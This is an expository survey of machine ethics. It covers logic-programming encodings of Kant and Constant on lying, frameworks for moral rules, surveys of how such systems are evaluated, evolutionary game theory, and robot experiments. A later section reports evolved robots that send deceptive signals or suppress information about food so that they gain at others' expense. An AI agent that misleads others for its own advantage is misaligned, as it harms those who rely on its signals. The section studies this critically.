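The first rule makes everyone a liar if the speaker adopts lying as a maxim. Nobody is then trusted, so there is no ideal world, and the constraint in the last line eliminates that answer set, leaving only the one in which the speaker tells the truth. If only Peter lies, the others can still trust one another, so the constraint is satisfied. The program therefore allows liars to exist but does not allow a general right to lie.

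The paper prints the condition of the fourth rule as `not trust(P)`. Read literally, this would reverse Kant's verdict, eliminating a society in which everyone is trusted and keeping one in which everyone lies. The version above follows Ganascia's explanation, which requires at least one trustworthy person.

Constant's position is a default rule with an exception. In simplified form:

```
tell(P,truth) :- asks(P), not undeserving(P).
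tell(P,lie) :- asks(P), undeserving(P).
undeserving(P) :- truth_causes(P,C), worse_than_lie(C).

asks(murderer).
truth_causes(murderer, murder).
worse_than_lie(murder).
```

Under the first rule, the program tells the truth to anyone who asks, unless it can prove that the person does not deserve it. The murderer does not deserve the truth because telling him would lead to something worse than a lie, so the program lies to him. If it lacked the fact about what the truth would cause, it would tell him where the friend is.

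Ganascia points out that, unlike the Aristotelian version, this program lies without an explicit statement that lying is better than denouncing someone. But its definition of "undeserving" still relies on ranking murder as worse than a lie. The definition also covers people who mean no harm. If an innocent neighbour asks where the friend is and would unwittingly pass the answer on to the murderer, she counts as undeserving too, because telling her the truth would have the same result as telling the murderer. A programmer who wanted to distinguish the two would need a fact about what each intends.

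Ganascia tested the programs on this one dilemma, and they returned the answers Kant and Constant were already known for. The test therefore showed only that the encoding reproduces its own example. That is enough for some of his purposes, such as teaching and finding hidden assumptions. For instance, he had to give "tell" an extra argument in Constant's program, for the person being told. Kant's version doesn't need it, because Kant treats a statement as a public act, whoever hears it. In *Modeling Ethical Rules of Lying with Answer Set Programming*, published the same year, he adds that solvers can help people compare ethical theories rigorously by deriving the consequences of each.

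### Separating causes from values

Ganascia later worked with Fiona Berreby and Gauvain Bourgne on a more general design, described in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (2017). They object that Pereira and Saptawijaya's trolley programs leave too much of the moral reasoning to the programmer. Their own answer set program divides the work among four models.

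The action model contains the starting situation, the conditions each event requires and the changes each event makes. The causal model then determines which events led to which. In the case of the bystander at the switch, throwing the switch puts the trolley on the side track. If a man is standing there, the trolley automatically hits him. Because the switch produced a condition that the collision required, the program infers that the collision is a consequence of throwing the switch. In the two-rule trolley program, someone had to enter this link by hand as `causes(divert, side_man_hit)`.

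Neither of these models contains any ethics. The model of the good evaluates events, for example by whether they violate someone's rights or display a value such as honesty, and weighs them partly by how many people they affect. The model of the right uses the causal information, and these evaluations if needed, to determine which actions are permissible. A utilitarian model of the right needs a model of the good, but a simple ban on lying does not.

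This lets researchers hold the facts of a case fixed and change only the ethics. In the footbridge case, they could keep the same trolley, man and causal chain, but replace a rule that maximises lives saved with one that forbids using a person as a means. Any change in the verdict must then come from the change of rule.

Berreby and colleagues say they want to move the burden of moral reasoning from the programmer to the program. They have done this for tracing causal chains, but people still have to list the rights and values and choose the weights. Defaults can also carry moral assumptions. Under their theory of rights, an event that involves people is bad with respect to a right if it negates that right, and good otherwise. So if the programmer forgets to state that an event violates someone's privacy, the program counts the event as good for privacy, although intuitively it should count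 as neither good nor bad.

In 2016, Nicolas Cointe, Grégory Bonnet and Olivier Boissier used answer set programming for agents that judge the ethics of other agents' behaviour as well as their own. The result depends on how much the judging agent knows about the other's beliefs and moral rules. Suppose two agents are playing the repeated donation game, and an observer whose own rule is to cooperate sees one of them defect. If the observer knows nothing else, it will judge the defection to be wrong. If it also knows that the agent plays Tit for Tat and that its partner defected in the previous round, it can recognise that the agent followed its own rule, though it may still reject that rule. Dyoub and her colleagues point out that the model is purely qualitative, so it has no degrees of rightness.

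They also describe later work by Marek Sergot, the first author of the Nationality Act paper, on a dilemma in which Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and will die unless he takes some from Carla, who is also diabetic. Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon had represented the problem as competing arguments, each promoting a value such as life or property, with the outcome depending on how an agent ranks those values. Sergot thought this representation did not work well and would not scale up. He instead used commands with conditions and exceptions, which he implemented in answer set programming. Such a command might forbid Hal to take the insulin unless his life depends on it, but still forbid it if Carla has none to spare. A single dilemma can show that this format is workable, but testing his point about scale would require a much larger collection of dilemmas.

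### Adding up pleasure and proving obligations

Jeremy, an advice program by Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen, is hand-written but calculates its recommendations instead of reasoning from default rules. It is named after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. As Pereira and Saptawijaya describe it, the user estimates the intensity, duration and likelihood of each affected person's pleasure or displeasure. Jeremy multiplies the three numbers for each person, adds up the results for each action and recommends the action with the highest total.

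Double effect depends on whether a death is a means or a side effect, but Jeremy's formula does not include this distinction. In the footbridge case, suppose a death counts as −100 once intensity and duration have been multiplied. Waiting leads to five certain deaths, for a total of −500. Pushing the man totals −100 if his body is sure to stop the trolley. If there is only a 30% chance that it will, the five still have a 70% chance of dying, and the total for pushing is −100 − 350 = −450. Jeremy would still recommend the push, as it would whenever the chance of success was above 20%. Unlike the two-rule trolley program, this method can rank the options in every case except a tie, but it needs numbers that nobody may be able to provide.

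Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello used deontic logic, which has special operators for obligation and permission. In their hospital example, one robot controls the life support of a patient whose organs could save other people, and a second is responsible for giving another patient an expensive painkiller. The researchers wrote several candidate codes, including harsh utilitarian ones under which a robot ought to end the life support or withhold the drug. They then used automated proof to establish what would happen if the robots obeyed each code, so that the hospital could choose one before switching the robots on.

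A proof of this kind covers every situation the premises describe, unlike a test on a few examples. But the premises in the hospital example include statements about how good or bad each outcome is, so anyone who disputes those statements can accept the proof and still reject the code.

Standard deontic logic also has difficulty with conflicting duties. If a robot has a duty to do something and a duty not to do it, the result is a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. *Rightful Machines*, a 2018 thesis, describes the standard system as inadequate and uses answer set programming to handle conflicts between legal duties. It also encodes Kant's problem of the murderer at the door as a conflict between truthfulness and philanthropy.

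### What counts as a test

Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, found 49 papers that describe 48 ethical machines. Their tables have 50 entries because they list one paper twice, once for each of two systems. Thirty entries are top-down, 7 are bottom-up and 13 are hybrids. The reviewers class 15 entries as based on duties or rules, 9 as based on consequences, 12 as combining theories, 4 as letting the user choose a theory, and 2 as judging case by case. They could not classify the remaining 8.

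The survey left out simulations of how ethics emerges among artificial agents, such as evolutionary simulations without any validation. That removed much of the work that would have enlarged the bottom-up group, so these numbers do not show that researchers have largely neglected evolution.

Tolmeijer and colleagues also recorded how each system had been evaluated. More than half had either no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios or a statement that the results looked reasonable, which the survey calls face validity. About half of the others had been tested against an outside standard, meaning the law or the judgements of experts or ordinary people. The rest relied on formal proof. The survey has entries for most of the systems above:

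| System | Evaluation recorded in the survey |
|---|---|
| Ganascia's rules on lying | Formal proof (model checker) |
| Deontic logic, in a 2005 paper by the hospital team | Formal proof (logical proof) |
| Berreby and colleagues' four models | Example scenarios |
| Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier's judging agents | Example scenarios |
| Pereira and Saptawijaya's trolley programs | Face validity |
| Atkinson and Bench-Capon's approach to moral dilemmas | Face validity |
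| Jeremy | None |

None of the encoded moral codes is recorded as tested against an outside standard. In Ganascia's case, "formal proof" means that a solver derived the consequences of his rules for one dilemma, so it may not be much stronger than "example scenarios". According to the survey, a system can be logically consistent and still need a separate check that it behaves as expected in different cases.

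Six entries in the survey were compared with expert judgement. One is Bruce McLaren's SIROCCO, which takes a new dilemma in engineering ethics and retrieves similar past cases and the relevant ethical principles. Its output can be checked against engineers' written professional code and their record of earlier cases. Most machine ethics has no such material. Almost three-quarters of the systems are not designed for any particular domain, and Tolmeijer and colleagues found no benchmarks, few data sets and no agreement on what the correct output would be. Published code was also rare, which makes it hard for others to try a system on new cases.

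Another survey from the same year, *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020), similarly describes objective validation as an unresolved problem. It discusses the dilemmas that researchers use as "whetstones" for their systems, and reports no consensus on which ethical theory suits which domain or which technique suits which theory.

*Computational Machine Ethics*, a more recent overview by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), treats the field as an attempt to build moral philosophy into an agent's decisions. It describes a 2024 survey of AI alignment, the effort to make systems behave in line with human intentions and values, as covering some of the same work but being less concerned with ethics. The field now also has specialised surveys, including one on machine learning of ethical judgements, where a system learns its standard from cases that people have already judged.

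## How does evolutionary search produce moral behaviour?

Kant, Constant and the drafters of the British Nationality Act each supplied a rule before anyone wrote a program. The designer of an evolutionary search supplies a way to score behaviour instead, and the computer looks for behaviour that scores well. A typical evolutionary algorithm runs like this:

1. Encode each strategy as a string that a program can copy and alter.
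2. Let the strategies act, and score each one. The rule that produces the score is the fitness function.
3. Select the strategies with the best scores and discard the worst.
4. Recombine some of the survivors by cutting two strings and swapping the ends.
5. Mutate a few letters at random.
6. Go back to step 2 with the new population.

Three letters can encode some simple strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The first letter is the opening move, the second is the reply to cooperation and the third is the reply to defection. CCC always cooperates and DDD always defects. CCD is Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. DCD does the same but defects first.

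Suppose the population contains one of each, and every pair plays ten rounds with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. DDD comes first with 33 points, 30 of them against CCC, which comes last. The program replaces CCC with a copy of DDD, but a mutation changes the copy's second letter, making it another DCD. In the second generation, DDD has no unconditional cooperator to exploit and comes last. The program replaces it with a copy of the new leader, CCD, this time without a mutation.

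| Strategy | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CCC** | 27 | – | – |
| **DDD** | 33 | 3 | – |
| **DCD** | 31 | 10 each (two players) | 20 each (two players) |
| **CCD** | 29 | 19 | 40 each (two players) |

Tit for Tat goes from third place to first because the other players have changed, while its own string and the scoring rule stay the same. The mutation also happened to favour it. If the mutation had changed the first letter of DDD instead of the second, DCD would have led the second generation with 12 points and Tit for Tat would have had 10. For this reason, researchers usually run such searches many times, with far more than four players.

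The example didn't need recombination because Tit for Tat was already in the first generation. If it hadn't been, crossing CCC with DDD could have produced it, just as Philipps got the conditional cooperator from CC and DD.

### Copying instead of breeding

Evolutionary game theory often uses a social-learning version of the loop, in which agents copy one another instead of having offspring. The computer picks two agents, A and B, at random and compares their payoffs, $f_A$ and $f_B$. A then adopts B's strategy with probability

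$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(f_B - f_A)}}$$

The intensity of selection, β, sets how strongly payoffs influence copying. If β is 1 and B earns 1 more than A, A copies B with a probability of about 0.73. B can also copy A, despite A's lower payoff, with a probability of about 0.27. If β is 0, payoffs make no difference and A copies B half the time. If β is 10, the same gap makes A almost certain to copy B.

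The formula comes from statistical physics, where β corresponds to the inverse of temperature. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, used it to cover everything from random drift to strict imitation of the more successful agent. They also calculated how likely a worse strategy is to take over by chance. In one of their examples, 20 agents play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with everyone else, and a cooperator's total is always 21 points below a defector's. If half the agents cooperate at the start, their formula gives cooperation a 50% chance of taking over when β is 0, about an 11% chance when β is 0.01, and a chance of less than one in a billion when β is 0.1.

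Population size can also affect the outcome. For Chicken, the standard equation for an infinite population predicts a lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors. A finite population without mutation must eventually become all cooperators or all defectors, because agents can't copy a strategy that has died out. In Traulsen and colleagues' example with 20 agents, cooperators took over about 15% of the time when β was 0.05 and about 2% when it was 0.1. It made little difference whether cooperators started as a quarter or three-quarters of the population.

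Copying is one of several update rules. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) also describes the Moran process, in which one individual reproduces at a time, and the Wright-Fisher process, in which a new generation replaces the entire old one. Han and Pereira's *Evolutionary Machine Ethics Synopsis* mentions a version in which the most successful agents make the most copies of themselves, while random eliminations keep the population from growing without limit. The formula for the probability of copying can also vary. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) considers a family of formulas, including a linear one, under which a larger payoff advantage never makes copying less likely.

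These choices matter because the formula above depends only on the difference between two payoffs. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) points out that this can make the process insensitive to some features of the game. In a large population playing the one-shot donation game, a defector earns exactly 1 more than a cooperator on average, whatever the mix of players. Raising the benefit from 3 to 300 would make a population of cooperators far better off, but it would not change any copying probability. If β is 1, cooperators would still copy defectors 73% of the time, and defectors would copy cooperators 27% of the time.

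### Reciprocators and defectors

Repeating the game changes the difference between the payoffs. Suppose another round follows each one with probability *w*, so that two players meet for 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average. The population contains only constant defectors and reciprocators. The reciprocators play Tit for Tat and, unlike Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, can't examine their partner's program.

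*Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* gives the general payoffs for this game. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the row player can expect to earn:

| | vs reciprocator | vs defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Reciprocator** | 2/(1 − *w*) | −1 |
| **Defector** | 3 | 0 |

A defector can exploit a reciprocator only in the first round, so only the payoff between two reciprocators depends on *w*.

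Let *x* be the share of reciprocators in a large population where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. A defector earns 3*x* on average, because it gains only from reciprocators. How well a reciprocator does depends on *w*:

- If *w* is 0, it earns 2*x* − (1 − *x*), or 3*x* − 1. This is always 1 less than a defector earns, so reciprocators never do better.
- If *w* is 0.5, it earns 4*x* − (1 − *x*), or 5*x* − 1. This is more than 3*x* once *x* is above one half.
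- If *w* is 0.9, it earns 20*x* − (1 − *x*), or 21*x* − 1. This is more than 3*x* once *x* is above one eighteenth.

For any *w* above 0, reciprocators do better when their share *x* is greater than (1 − *w*)/(2*w*). If *w* is one third or less, this threshold is at least 1, so *x* can't exceed it. More generally, for a benefit *b* and a cost *c*, the probability of another round, *w*, must be greater than *c*/*b*.

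Selection makes reciprocators rarer below the threshold and more common above it. One population can therefore end in universal defection and another with identical rules in universal cooperation because they started with different numbers of reciprocators. *Optimal migration promotes the outbreak of cooperation in heterogeneous populations* (2012) finds the same pattern with other payoffs and a fixed number of rounds. With four rounds, Tit for Tat takes over if it starts above 20% of the population, and that threshold falls sharply as the number of rounds increases.

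Reciprocators must first become common enough to pass the threshold, and in a small population this can happen by chance. Suppose 20 agents each play everyone else, *w* is 0.9 and β is 1. Reciprocators now do better than defectors only if there are at least three of them, because a reciprocator can't play against itself. Applying the copying formula to the agents' average payoffs gives a single reciprocator about a 10% chance of taking over the population, compared with 5% under pure drift. Three reciprocators have about a 78% chance.

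Chance can also undo cooperation. In a population of reciprocators, an unconditional cooperator earns as much as everyone else, so its numbers can drift upwards. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) describes how this can let defectors back in. If *w* is 0.9 and 70% of the population cooperates unconditionally while the rest reciprocate, everyone earns 20. A new defector earns 30 from each unconditional cooperator and 3 from each reciprocator, averaging 21.9, so defection spreads. Danielson had seen the same weakness in conditional cooperators.

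### Where the moral content enters

In each of these examples, the designer chose the game, the payoffs, who meets whom and what counts as success. Those choices decide whether cooperation can spread, even though nobody wrote an instruction to cooperate. For example, at *w* = 0.5, reducing the benefit from 3 to 2 stops reciprocators from ever doing better than defectors.

How players are matched can matter as much as the payoffs. Suppose a share *r* of each player's meetings is with its own type, and the rest are with players drawn at random. *Evolution of Cooperation* shows that unconditional cooperation can then resist defectors even in a one-shot game, if *r* is greater than *c*/*b*, which is one third with our numbers. If *r* is one half, a rare defector meets cooperators only half the time and earns 1.5, while the cooperators earn about 2. Han and Pereira add that a modeller has to decide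 whether partners can meet again, how much they remember about each other, and whether an agent can refuse a partner.

The designer's choice of encoding limits the strategies that selection can find. If an encoding had only two letters, one for the reply to cooperation and one for the reply to defection, it could not distinguish Tit for Tat from DCD, which differ only in the opening move. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) proves that, in its version of the game, allowing more complex strategies shrinks the proportion of starting populations that end in pure defection to zero in the limit the proof considers. The paper adds that strategies of that complexity may be unrealistic in practice and too demanding to learn.

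The most direct way to put moral content into the search is through the fitness function. In the one-shot donation game, suppose the designer scores each player by the pair's combined payoff instead of the player's own. Two cooperators score 4 each, a cooperator and a defector score 2 each, and two defectors score 0. Cooperating always adds 2 to a player's score, whatever the partner does, so cooperation spreads even though *w* is 0. The search procedure and the players' moves are the same as before. The designer has specified that a partner's payoff counts as much as the player's own, but has not written a rule telling players to cooperate.

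Evolving an agent for the trolley problem works in the same way. Suppose a two-letter string determines whether an agent diverts the trolley onto the side track and whether it pushes the man off the footbridge. If fitness is the net number of lives saved, each action adds 4, and the winning agent does both. If fitness is agreement with the majority of visitors to Hauser and colleagues' website, the winning agent diverts the trolley but does not push the man. The second agent treats the two cases differently only because most visitors had already done so, and neither agent has a rule about means and side effects.

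An evolutionary designer still makes moral choices, but often less obviously, through settings such as payoffs, than someone who writes `impermissible(push)`. A Prolog programmer can usually predict what a new rule will forbid in a given case, whereas a designer who changes a payoff may have to run the simulation to see the effect, and may not realise that the change is a moral decision. This unpredictability can help when the aim is to discover what a set of conditions leads to, but it is less desirable when the designer already knows what the machine should do and needs it to do exactly that.

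### Howard and Muntean's proposal

A fitness function based on human judgements is close to what the philosophers Don Howard and Ioan Muntean propose for a machine that makes moral decisions on its own. In *Artificial Moral Cognition*, they argue that designers should not build moral agents on rule-following procedures. Their agent would learn to recognise moral patterns in data about how people behave. *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)* (Muntean and Howard, 2016) describes the task as classifying actions as morally right, wrong or neutral. In a new situation, the agent is supposed to predict behaviour consistent with the examples it has learned from.

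They recommend neuroevolution, which is evolutionary search over neural networks. A neural network turns numbers that describe a case into an output by multiplying them by adjustable weights and combining the results. The string that mutates is the list of these weights. NEAT, a well-known method developed by Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen, can also add units and connections, so the network's structure evolves along with its weights.

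Howard and Muntean take an example from the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who compared rich countries to lifeboats with limited room, surrounded by swimmers who want to get in. A small, made-up version shows how neuroevolution could work on such a case. Two numbers describe each situation, the empty places in the boat and the swimmers within reach, and the action is to take all the swimmers aboard. Suppose people judge this right with five places and two swimmers or with three places and three swimmers, but wrong with one place and six swimmers.

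The smallest possible network multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and classifies the action as right if the total is above zero. With a weight of 1 on places and 0 on swimmers, the totals are 5, 3 and 1, so the network classifies the action as right in every case and matches people's judgements in two of the three. If a mutation changes the second weight to −0.8, the totals become 3.4, 0.6 and −3.8, and the network matches all three judgements. Selection keeps the mutant. It classifies overloading the boat as wrong in these cases because people judged it wrong, although nobody wrote a rule against it.

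A realistic network would need many more inputs, such as whether the swimmers are children or whether the people already aboard have agreed to take a risk. Howard and Muntean hope that such a network would develop something like character. They treat moral traits as dispositions, or stable tendencies to respond in certain ways, and call their view "moral dispositional functionalism". Functionalism identifies a state by what it does rather than what it is made of. On this view, a network that reliably responds to people in danger across many situations could have a trait that works like a human virtue, even if no single weight represents "helpfulness".

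This is why they connect the model with virtue ethics, which puts an agent's character before rules about individual acts. They also connect it with moral particularism, the view that moral judgement does not depend on general principles. Particularists hold that a consideration that favours an action in one situation may count against it in another. For example, a promise usually gives someone a reason to act, but perhaps not if it was a promise to help with a murder. A network with enough units can represent such interactions without a separate exception for each one. A logic program can represent them too, but a person has to notice each exception or give the system another way to learn it.

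Howard and Muntean wrote MATLAB code for their model and offer the code and data on request. But they assess the lifeboat example and the extension to NEAT only briefly, and the 2016 paper argues that neuroevolution is a "promising" tool for the model. Their work is therefore better evidence that someone can specify such an agent than that the agent would judge well. The claim that evolved networks could acquire stable virtues is still a proposal. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022), published five years after *Artificial Moral Cognition*, claims to present the first technical implementation of artificial virtuous agents in moral simulations, so Stenseke evidently did not count Howard and Muntean's model as one.

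Another problem is that Howard and Muntean want to use data about people's typical behaviour, which alone doesn't show what people think is right. If most people in lifeboats leave swimmers behind, they may believe they should, or they may be afraid, panicking or failing to act on their beliefs. Someone has to label the behaviour as right or wrong, or decide that typical behaviour is good enough to imitate. Either way, that person supplies much of the content of the agent's morality, as does whoever scores the trolley players.

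### Evolution and reinforcement learning

Writers on bottom-up machine ethics often group evolutionary search with reinforcement learning. In both, a designer provides a numerical score and behaviour forms through trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a single agent usually adjusts its behaviour in response to rewards during its lifetime. In a basic evolutionary algorithm, each individual keeps the same strategy for life, and the population changes because some strategies leave more copies than others.

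For example, a learning agent might begin the prisoner's dilemma with an estimated value of 0 for each move. It defects against a cooperator, earns 3, and moves its estimate for defection a tenth of the way towards that reward, to 0.3, which makes it more likely to defect in the next round. DDD earns the same 3 but does not learn from it. The reward only adds to DDD's total, which the program compares with the other totals at the end of the generation.

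The learner uses more of the available information than an evolutionary algorithm does, because it can connect a reward with the move that came before it. An evolutionary algorithm needs only the final score, which makes it useful when nobody can tell which of a hundred decisions produced a good result, but it may have to test very many agents. Designers can also combine the two, for example by evolving a network's initial weights and then letting each network learn during its lifetime.

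The copying formula makes the distinction between evolutionary search and reinforcement learning less obvious, because an agent that copies a neighbour also changes its behaviour during its lifetime. But it adopts the neighbour's whole strategy after comparing their payoffs, whereas a reinforcement learner works from its own rewards. If every agent always defects, copying alone will never produce a cooperator, but a reinforcement learner that occasionally tries a random move can start cooperating.

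## What have evolved agents turned out to do?

A three-letter string can encode Tit for Tat, but it lets a player respond only to its partner's last move. Axelrod (1987), in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, gave each player a string of 70 letters. Sixty-four of them set the player's move after each possible history of the last three rounds (four outcomes per round, so 4 × 4 × 4), and the other six provide an assumed history for the start of the game. That makes $2^{70}$ possible strings, far too many to check one by one.

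Axelrod began with 20 random strings and let each play 151 rounds against each of eight opponents. He chose the eight from the 62 entries in his second tournament because a strategy's scores against them predict almost exactly how it would do against the whole field. The best scorers had the most offspring, with crossover and occasional mutation. Each run lasted 50 generations, and he did 40 runs.

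In most runs, the players evolved a strategy close to Tit for Tat. The evolved players matched Tit for Tat's choices 95% of the time. They kept cooperating with a partner who cooperated, retaliated against an unprovoked defection, and stopped retaliating once cooperation resumed. Nobody had built reciprocity into the program, which started from random letters.

In 11 of the 40 runs, however, the median player did substantially better than Tit for Tat by exploiting one of its eight opponents. It defected in the first round, and sometimes in the second, and used the opponent's response to identify it. It then exploited the one opponent that tolerated defection and established cooperation with most of the others. No human entrant in the tournaments had managed that. Axelrod had found that successful entries were "nice", meaning that they never defected first, but selection removed this trait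 because one opponent could be exploited. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator profits from generous players in much the same way.

Axelrod didn't think these players were better than Tit for Tat in general, because the pushover stayed in the field however badly it did. If it could have died out, the players exploiting it would have driven it out and lost their advantage. In ten further runs, he had the 20 players meet one another instead of the fixed eight, so the field changed as they evolved. Cooperation fell at first, since most random strings hardly respond to what a partner does, and defection is the best reply to a partner that doesn't respond. After 10 or 20 generations, some reciprocators appeared, did well with one another and spread.

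He also observed that some three-round histories hardly ever come up, so selection has almost no effect on the letters that cover them. Those letters are whatever the successful ancestors happened to carry. If an evolved player were used outside its simulation, in an environment where such histories are common, it would follow instructions that nobody had chosen and that had barely been tested.

### Four designs for a moral sense

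Spronck and Berendsen (2009), in *Evolutionary Ethics in Agent Societies*, thought the prisoner's dilemma was too simple to support conclusions about ethics in general, so they built a small simulated world. It starts with 200 agents on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each agent loses 10 units of health per round, regains up to 20 from a cell of food, and dies when it has no health left. It has between five and seven if-then rules, which test conditions such as its own health or the age of the nearest agent. A rule can make the agent wander, forage, steal 25 units of health from another agent, or give another agent a quarter of its own health.

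Agents that survive for 18 rounds and have at least 50 units of health can have children, who inherit a mix of both parents' rules, occasionally with a mutation. The researchers classed stealing as "destructive egoism", sharing as "true altruism", and foraging and wandering as "social investment". They ran each design for 20,000 rounds and recorded what the adults did in the last 5,000. The table gives averages over 20 runs, and wandering makes up the rest of the adults' actions.

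| Design | Forage | Steal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal agents | 53.6% | 45.9% | 0.2% |
| Family, with a built-in parental instinct | 69.5% | 29.3% | 0.8% |
| Family, with 900 agents and no stealing | 82.1% | – | 15.5% |
| Memory of past dealings | 62.4% | 36.5% | 0.4% |
| Reputation that follows the balance of gifts and thefts | 62.3% | 35.0% | 0.2% |
| Reputation: one gift makes an agent "friendly" for life | 55.7% | 37.8% | 3.7% |
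| Reputation: one theft makes an agent "hostile" for life | 70.3% | 20.0% | 0.2% |

The minimal agents formed stable societies in which almost half of all actions were thefts. Sharing did not benefit the giver, because the recipient could not remember the gift. Memory reduced stealing but did not make sharing worthwhile, and Spronck and Berendsen suggest that the agents lived too briefly and moved around too widely for the same two to meet often. This corresponds to a low probability of another round in the repeated donation game.

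The family design gave children such weak abilities that they could not survive without help. All 20 societies died out within 150 rounds. The researchers then added an instinct to feed one's children, which kept the societies alive, but no sharing evolved beyond that. Finally, they removed the instinct and the option to steal, started with 900 agents, and ran the simulation 2,000 times. In the 20 societies that survived, parents shared with their children.

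That 15.5% is the study's highest figure for altruism, but it comes from 1% of the runs, in a world where the designers had removed theft. Children starved without gifts, so any society that lasted was almost certain to include sharing.

In the reputation design where one theft marked an agent as hostile for life, stealing fell to less than half the level seen among minimal agents. Under the surviving rules, agents stole from those already marked as hostile. The classification counts this as destructive egoism, like any other theft, but it could equally be called punishment, and the percentages aren't enough to decide which description is right. When one gift marked an agent as friendly for life, a little sharing evolved, but an agent could give once and then steal for the rest of its life without losing the label.

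Spronck and Berendsen conclude that ethical behaviour can evolve even in a simple society under the right circumstances, and they think this makes an evolutionary explanation of human morality more credible. Their results support the first claim better than the second. Most settings produced a stable society of foragers and thieves, and the agents showed much altruism only after the researchers removed the main alternative.

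### Robots that share food

According to Hamilton's rule, which W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, an altruistic trait such as giving becomes more common if *rb* is greater than *c*, where *c* is the cost to the altruist, *b* is the benefit to the recipient, and *r* is how closely the two are related. The same condition applies to unconditional cooperators who meet their own type more often than chance would suggest, because relatedness is one cause of such meetings.

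In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) tested the rule on simulated robots. They modelled a real matchbox-sized robot with two wheels, six sensors and a neural network with 33 weights. Groups of eight had 60 seconds to push food items to a white wall. When a robot succeeded, one output of its network determined whether it kept a reward of *c* or gave the other seven a reward of *b* to split.

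The researchers evolved 200 groups at a time for 500 generations. They controlled relatedness within groups by cloning. Eight clones had an *r* of 1, eight random robots had an *r* of 0, and mixed groups fell in between. They tested five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and evolved 20 separate populations for each of the 25 combinations.

The robots shared about half their food at the start, because their weights were random. By the end, they shared most of it when *r* was above *c*/*b* and very little when *r* was below. When the two were equal, the average stayed near one half and populations diverged from one another, as expected if selection favoured neither keeping nor sharing.

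This is good evidence that Hamilton's rule is robust, because the usual derivations assume that mutations have small, independent effects, and in these robots they often did not. The researchers changed one weight by an eighth of its range in thousands of evolved robots. This altered a robot's level of sharing by more than a quarter in 13.8% of cases in one of the two combinations they examined, and in 45.2% of cases in the other. An engineer might worry that a small change to the network could remove a disposition to share that had evolved over 500 generations.

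The experiment is weaker evidence about moral machines. Each trial had the same eight food items, and a sharing robot gave up only points towards reproduction, although MIT Technology Review (2011) described the sharing as a way to help fellow robots survive lean times. The robots could not recognise relatives, remember anyone or choose whom to help. The researchers decided who was in each group and what a gift was worth, and those two decisions determined whether altruism evolved.

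### Did the robots learn to lie?

In two earlier Lausanne experiments, each robot had a blue light that others could see. A square arena contained food and poison, which both glowed red, so a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Robots gained a point for each moment at the food and lost one for each moment at the poison. Only eight of the ten robots in a group fitted around the food, so a robot that attracted others to it could lose its place.

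Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, evolved colonies of either clones or unrelated robots, and selected either the best individuals or the best colonies. For each of the four combinations, they ran 20 populations of 100 colonies for 500 generations. In three combinations, the light helped robots find food. When clones evolved under colony selection, the robots in 12 populations came to light up near the food and approach the light. In the other 8, they tended to light up near the poison, and in nearly all of those populations they avoided the light.

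The food signal worked better, with an average score of about 260 against 197, but 8 of the 20 populations settled on the other one. No population switched signals in the last 200 generations, because changing either the signalling or the response would have broken a working system.

Only unrelated robots under individual selection evolved what the paper calls deceptive signalling. They tended to light up when they were far from the food. In 17 of the 20 populations, robots still moved towards blue light, and these colonies did worse than colonies whose lights the researchers had disabled.

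Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, studied this last combination more closely. When they forced robots to flash at random, the light still revealed where the food was, because the robots gathered there. When they let the flashing evolve, the light was most informative in generation 16. After that, robots flashed less and less near the food.

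The robots never all stopped lighting up near the food. In the last ten generations, 61.5% never lit up there, but 11.2% did so more than half the time. Hiding the food is an advantage only while other robots follow the light. As the light became a less reliable sign of food, the robots followed it less, so selection against revealing the food weakened.

Press accounts were simpler. Live Science titled its article *Robots Learn to Lie*, and Popular Science (2009) wrote that the robots "learned to lie to each other". Abrams, in *Robots Evolve And Learn How to Lie*, described "cheater" robots that lit up to signal to the others that poison was food, and heroic ones that died to save their companions.

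Each robot kept the same weights for life and only the population changed, so the robots did not learn in the ordinary sense. In the 2009 experiment, most of them came to withhold a signal rather than send a false one. The 2007 signals did mislead other robots, but the paper reports that robots emitted light far from the food in general, with no special signal that passed poison off as food. No robot died for the others, since poison only lowered a robot's score.

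Such a robot might not be able to lie at all. A liar usually says something she believes is false to make someone else believe it. These networks had about 30 weights, which connected the sensors directly to two motors and a lamp, and contained no representation of what another robot believed. Ganascia's programs about the murderer at the door at least have a separate term for telling a lie. Biologists call a signal "deceptive" if it misleads others to the sender's advantage, whatever is going on inside the sender, and in that sense the 2007 robots were deceptive.

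The robots evolved helpful or misleading signals depending on whether selection rewarded them for one another's success, even though the task and the lamp were the same. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* makes the similar point that swarms do better at the user's objective the more closely each robot's interest matches the group's welfare. An engineer who wants honest signals within a team could therefore start by scoring the robots as a team, although this would not make them honest towards anyone outside it.

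### Promises and those who break them

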